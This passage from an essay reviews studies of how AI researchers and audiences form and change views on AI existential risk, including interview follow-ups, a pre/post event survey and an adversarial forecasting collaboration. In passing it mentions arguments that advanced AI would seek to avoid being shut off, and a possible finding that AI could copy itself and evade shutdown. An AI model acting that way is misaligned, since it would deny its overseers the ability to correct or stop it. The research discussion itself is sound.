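This criticism doesn't show that Field is wrong. Some people haven't heard the arguments, and for them ignorance is the correct explanation. His randomly assigned readings were a better test than the correlation, but the results were inconclusive.

Longer interviews give his suggestion some support. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) analysed interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers, held in February and March 2022. They were part of the series from which Field later took his nine statements. Gates presented two arguments to each researcher: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to find both arguments valid.

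But researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.37, among 67 people). Perhaps people there hear the arguments more often, or are more comfortable agreeing with something that sounds strange. Gates didn't correct for the large number of correlations in the analysis, so this one could be a fluke, although its p-value of 0.002 makes that less likely.

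Almost everyone who worried about AGI thought it would be built. Someone who doesn't think so can remain sceptical without learning the other terms used in the debate.

### What happens when people hear them

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, though none of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

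Those answers show that a long conversation can stay with people, but not how much anyone's views changed or in which direction, because Gates asked only whether there had been a lasting effect. A researcher who came away more convinced that the arguments were wrong could truthfully have said yes. There was also no comparison group, and someone who has enjoyed an hour's conversation may not want to tell the interviewer it made no difference.

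Gates found that neither researchers' initial sympathy nor the date when they expected AGI predicted who would report a lasting effect. If sceptics mainly lacked information, the least sympathetic might have been the most likely to change. The effect may have been larger for people new to the subject, but Gates was unsure.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that newcomers' views shifted more. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose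 from about 50% to about 70%.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing.) The median makes the change look larger than it was, because the survey grouped estimates into wide bands. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band.

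Before the hour-long talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. Afterwards, the more familiar people gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. The talk had produced a correlation strong enough for Field's diagram, but in the opposite direction from his survey, where familiarity went with more concern. A correlation between knowledge and worry can therefore depend on what people have heard most recently.

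The study has several weaknesses. Attendees had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers among them probably weren't typical of newcomers in general. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers right after the talk, even anonymously. They also rated their prior knowledge only after the talk. Soares, whose talk the study evaluated, is one of its two authors. The survey had no question about when AGI should be built, so it can't show whether a more worried person would want it later.

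The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment that allowed much more time for argument and found much less change. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters, to read, talk and make forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

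At the start, the median worried participant thought there was a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic thought there was a 0.10% chance. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's was still nearly 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

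By then the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. It also counts against unfamiliarity with the arguments as the main reason for these sceptics' views. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly and had probably already thought about the issue, so an AI researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might respond quite differently.

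Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant thinking this century, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave those arguments more weight and pointed to the many large animals that died out after people arrived.

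These are differences in how to think about the future generally, so an article about off switches is unlikely to remove them. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap between them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

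Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The attack on Hugging Face may count as one, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people again. Both groups also thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be very informative. It is sensible to take notice of well-informed colleagues, but if everyone in a group does so, they can end up sharing several logically unrelated opinions, which will then correlate.

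Opponents who work together can converge more than this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had worked on joint projects with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Facts can shift even beliefs that seem immune to them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot answered each person's own evidence for a conspiracy theory, and belief fell substantially and durably. That suggests Field's readings may have failed partly because they didn't address each reader's objection. However, a chatbot can explain to someone who thinks the moon landing was faked why the flag appeared to wave, whereas nobody can produce a similar fact about whether AGI will obey its owners.

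### Using the correlations

A correlation between two views can help in guessing one from the other. Suppose we know only whether a researcher is more or less confident in the off switch than the typical researcher, and we guess whether they want AGI sooner or later than the typical researcher does. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance of guessing right is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 gives a 58% chance, not much better than a coin toss. Among the US public, perceived risk and support for a slowdown have a correlation of 0.60, which gives a 70% chance.

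The correlations can also show where a conversation should start. Researchers who want AGI soon and researchers who want it much later would do better to discuss off switches than whether safety work wastes time, since only 17% of Field's respondents thought it does. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the worried group's most important questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, so each side could end up answering the question that would change its own mind rather than the other side's.

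The correlation in Field's data describes what people said in 2024, so it can't show who is right about off switches. It would stay the same even if engineers proved tomorrow that an AGI would always, or never, be easy to shut down.

A belief can also be true even if the people who hold it stand to gain from it. If confidence in the off switch were highest among people with shares in AI companies, that would be a good reason to check their evidence carefully, but it wouldn't make the switch any less reliable. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people with a financial or political stake. The same applies to a safety researcher whose job depends on AI being dangerous.

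A group's opinion is better evidence when the group has a record of being right about similar questions. Structural engineers' opinions about a bridge deserve attention because many earlier bridges have tested their judgment. Nobody, including superforecasters, has that kind of record with AGI.

A correlation is also a risky basis for a campaign. A group that wants a pause might notice that people who doubt AGI could be switched off tend to want it later, and spend its money spreading that doubt. This would work only if the doubt makes people want AGI later. If people have the doubt because they already dislike AI, the campaign would only give them another reason to dislike it.

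Even if a perfect experiment showed that better evidence about off switches makes people want AGI sooner, it would not settle whether they should, because that also depends on what they value.
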